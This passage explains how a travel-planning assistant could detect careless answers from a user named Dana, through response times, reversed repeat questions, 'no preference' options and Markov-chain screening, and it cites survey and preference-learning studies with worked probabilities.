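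The assistant can record response time without asking Dana any extra questions. A quick answer may be careless, but it may also show that she feels strongly. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) cites psychological research in which people decided faster when their preference was stronger. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) used this link to learn people's preferences between images better than from their choices alone. An assistant that discounted fast answers could therefore give too little weight to the ones Dana is surest of.

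A common rule flags people who average less than two seconds per item. When Biemann and colleagues applied it to people who had given the same answer to every item, it caught 80% of them in a personality test but only 46% in a test of job interests. Suppose a tenth of Dana's answers are careless, and that half of the careless answers and 5% of the careful ones take under two seconds. An answer that fast then has a 53% chance of being careless. Five answers in a row, each faster than anyone could read the question, would be convincing evidence of carelessness, but most inattentive people are slower than that.

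**Repeating a question in reworded or reversed form** tests one preference. If Dana's two answers have independent error rates of 10%, they agree 82% of the time, and when they agree, the chance that both are wrong is 1.2%. When they conflict, one is wrong, but the assistant can't tell which. A conflict is also weak evidence that Dana is careless in general. If one user in ten answers at random and the rest are wrong 10% of the time, a user who contradicts herself has a 24% chance of being one of the random ones.

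Only a reversed question, such as "Would you rather explore without a guide?", can detect someone who says yes to everything. Either kind of repeat uses one of the five questions, so the assistant learns about only four preferences. It may also annoy Dana more than a new question would, since the annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study found avoidable questions the most tiring.

A "no preference" option adds only a few words to read and lets people tell the assistant that they have no preference instead of guessing. Suppose the assistant is searching for one of 1,000 products and people lack an answer to a fifth of its questions. If they say so, the search takes at least 12 or 13 questions on average. If they guess, a tenth of all answers are wrong and the assistant can't tell which, so it takes at least 19.

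People who do have a preference may choose a "no opinion" option to save effort. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. People chose the option more often when they had little education, when they put little effort into answering, and when the question came late in the survey. Leaving it out did not make answers less consistent over time. Krosnick and colleagues conclude that offering the option may not improve the data and may hide real opinions.

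Those results concern surveys on public issues, where a researcher wants to know every opinion, but an assistant often doesn't need the user's opinion on a particular question. Dana loses little by saying she has no preference about the view, even if she would have liked the river. But if she says the same about stairs because she wants to finish the questions, her mother suffers for four days. It therefore makes sense to offer "no preference" as an option for matters of taste but not for hard requirements. The assistant can't tell how carefully Dana is answering from one "no preference" among five answers. If all five are "no preference", she is either easy to please or tired of the questions, and in both cases the assistant should stop asking and show her a plan.

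**Markov-chain screening**, which Biemann and colleagues developed, looks for people whose next answer is predictable from their last. It counts how often each answer follows each other answer. If n(i, j) is the number of times that answer j follows answer i, and n(i) is the number of times that any answer follows i, then

score = sum of n(i, j)² ÷ n(i), divided by the number of answers minus one

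Someone who always picks "4" scores 1, the maximum. Someone who goes up and down the scale (1-2-3-4-5-4-3-2-1-2) scores 0.67. The method can catch this pattern, which a simple search for runs of one answer would miss. In the personality test, traits that should be nearly unrelated had an average correlation of 0.37 among the 5% of people with the highest scores and 0.13 among everyone else, so the scores seem to pick out poor answers.

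The method fails with five answers. Suppose Dana rates five activities 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3. No rating appears twice, so each is followed by only one other, and she scores 1, the same as someone who picked "4" five times. Biemann and colleagues recommend at least twenty items with similar answer options, and they found that the method cannot detect random answers. Screening takes no effort from users, but an assistant that asked fifteen extra questions to make it work would probably cause the carelessness it was trying to detect. It could instead collect twenty ratings over several trips, but the score would then reflect Dana's habits over months, not whether she was paying attention when she answered about Lisbon.
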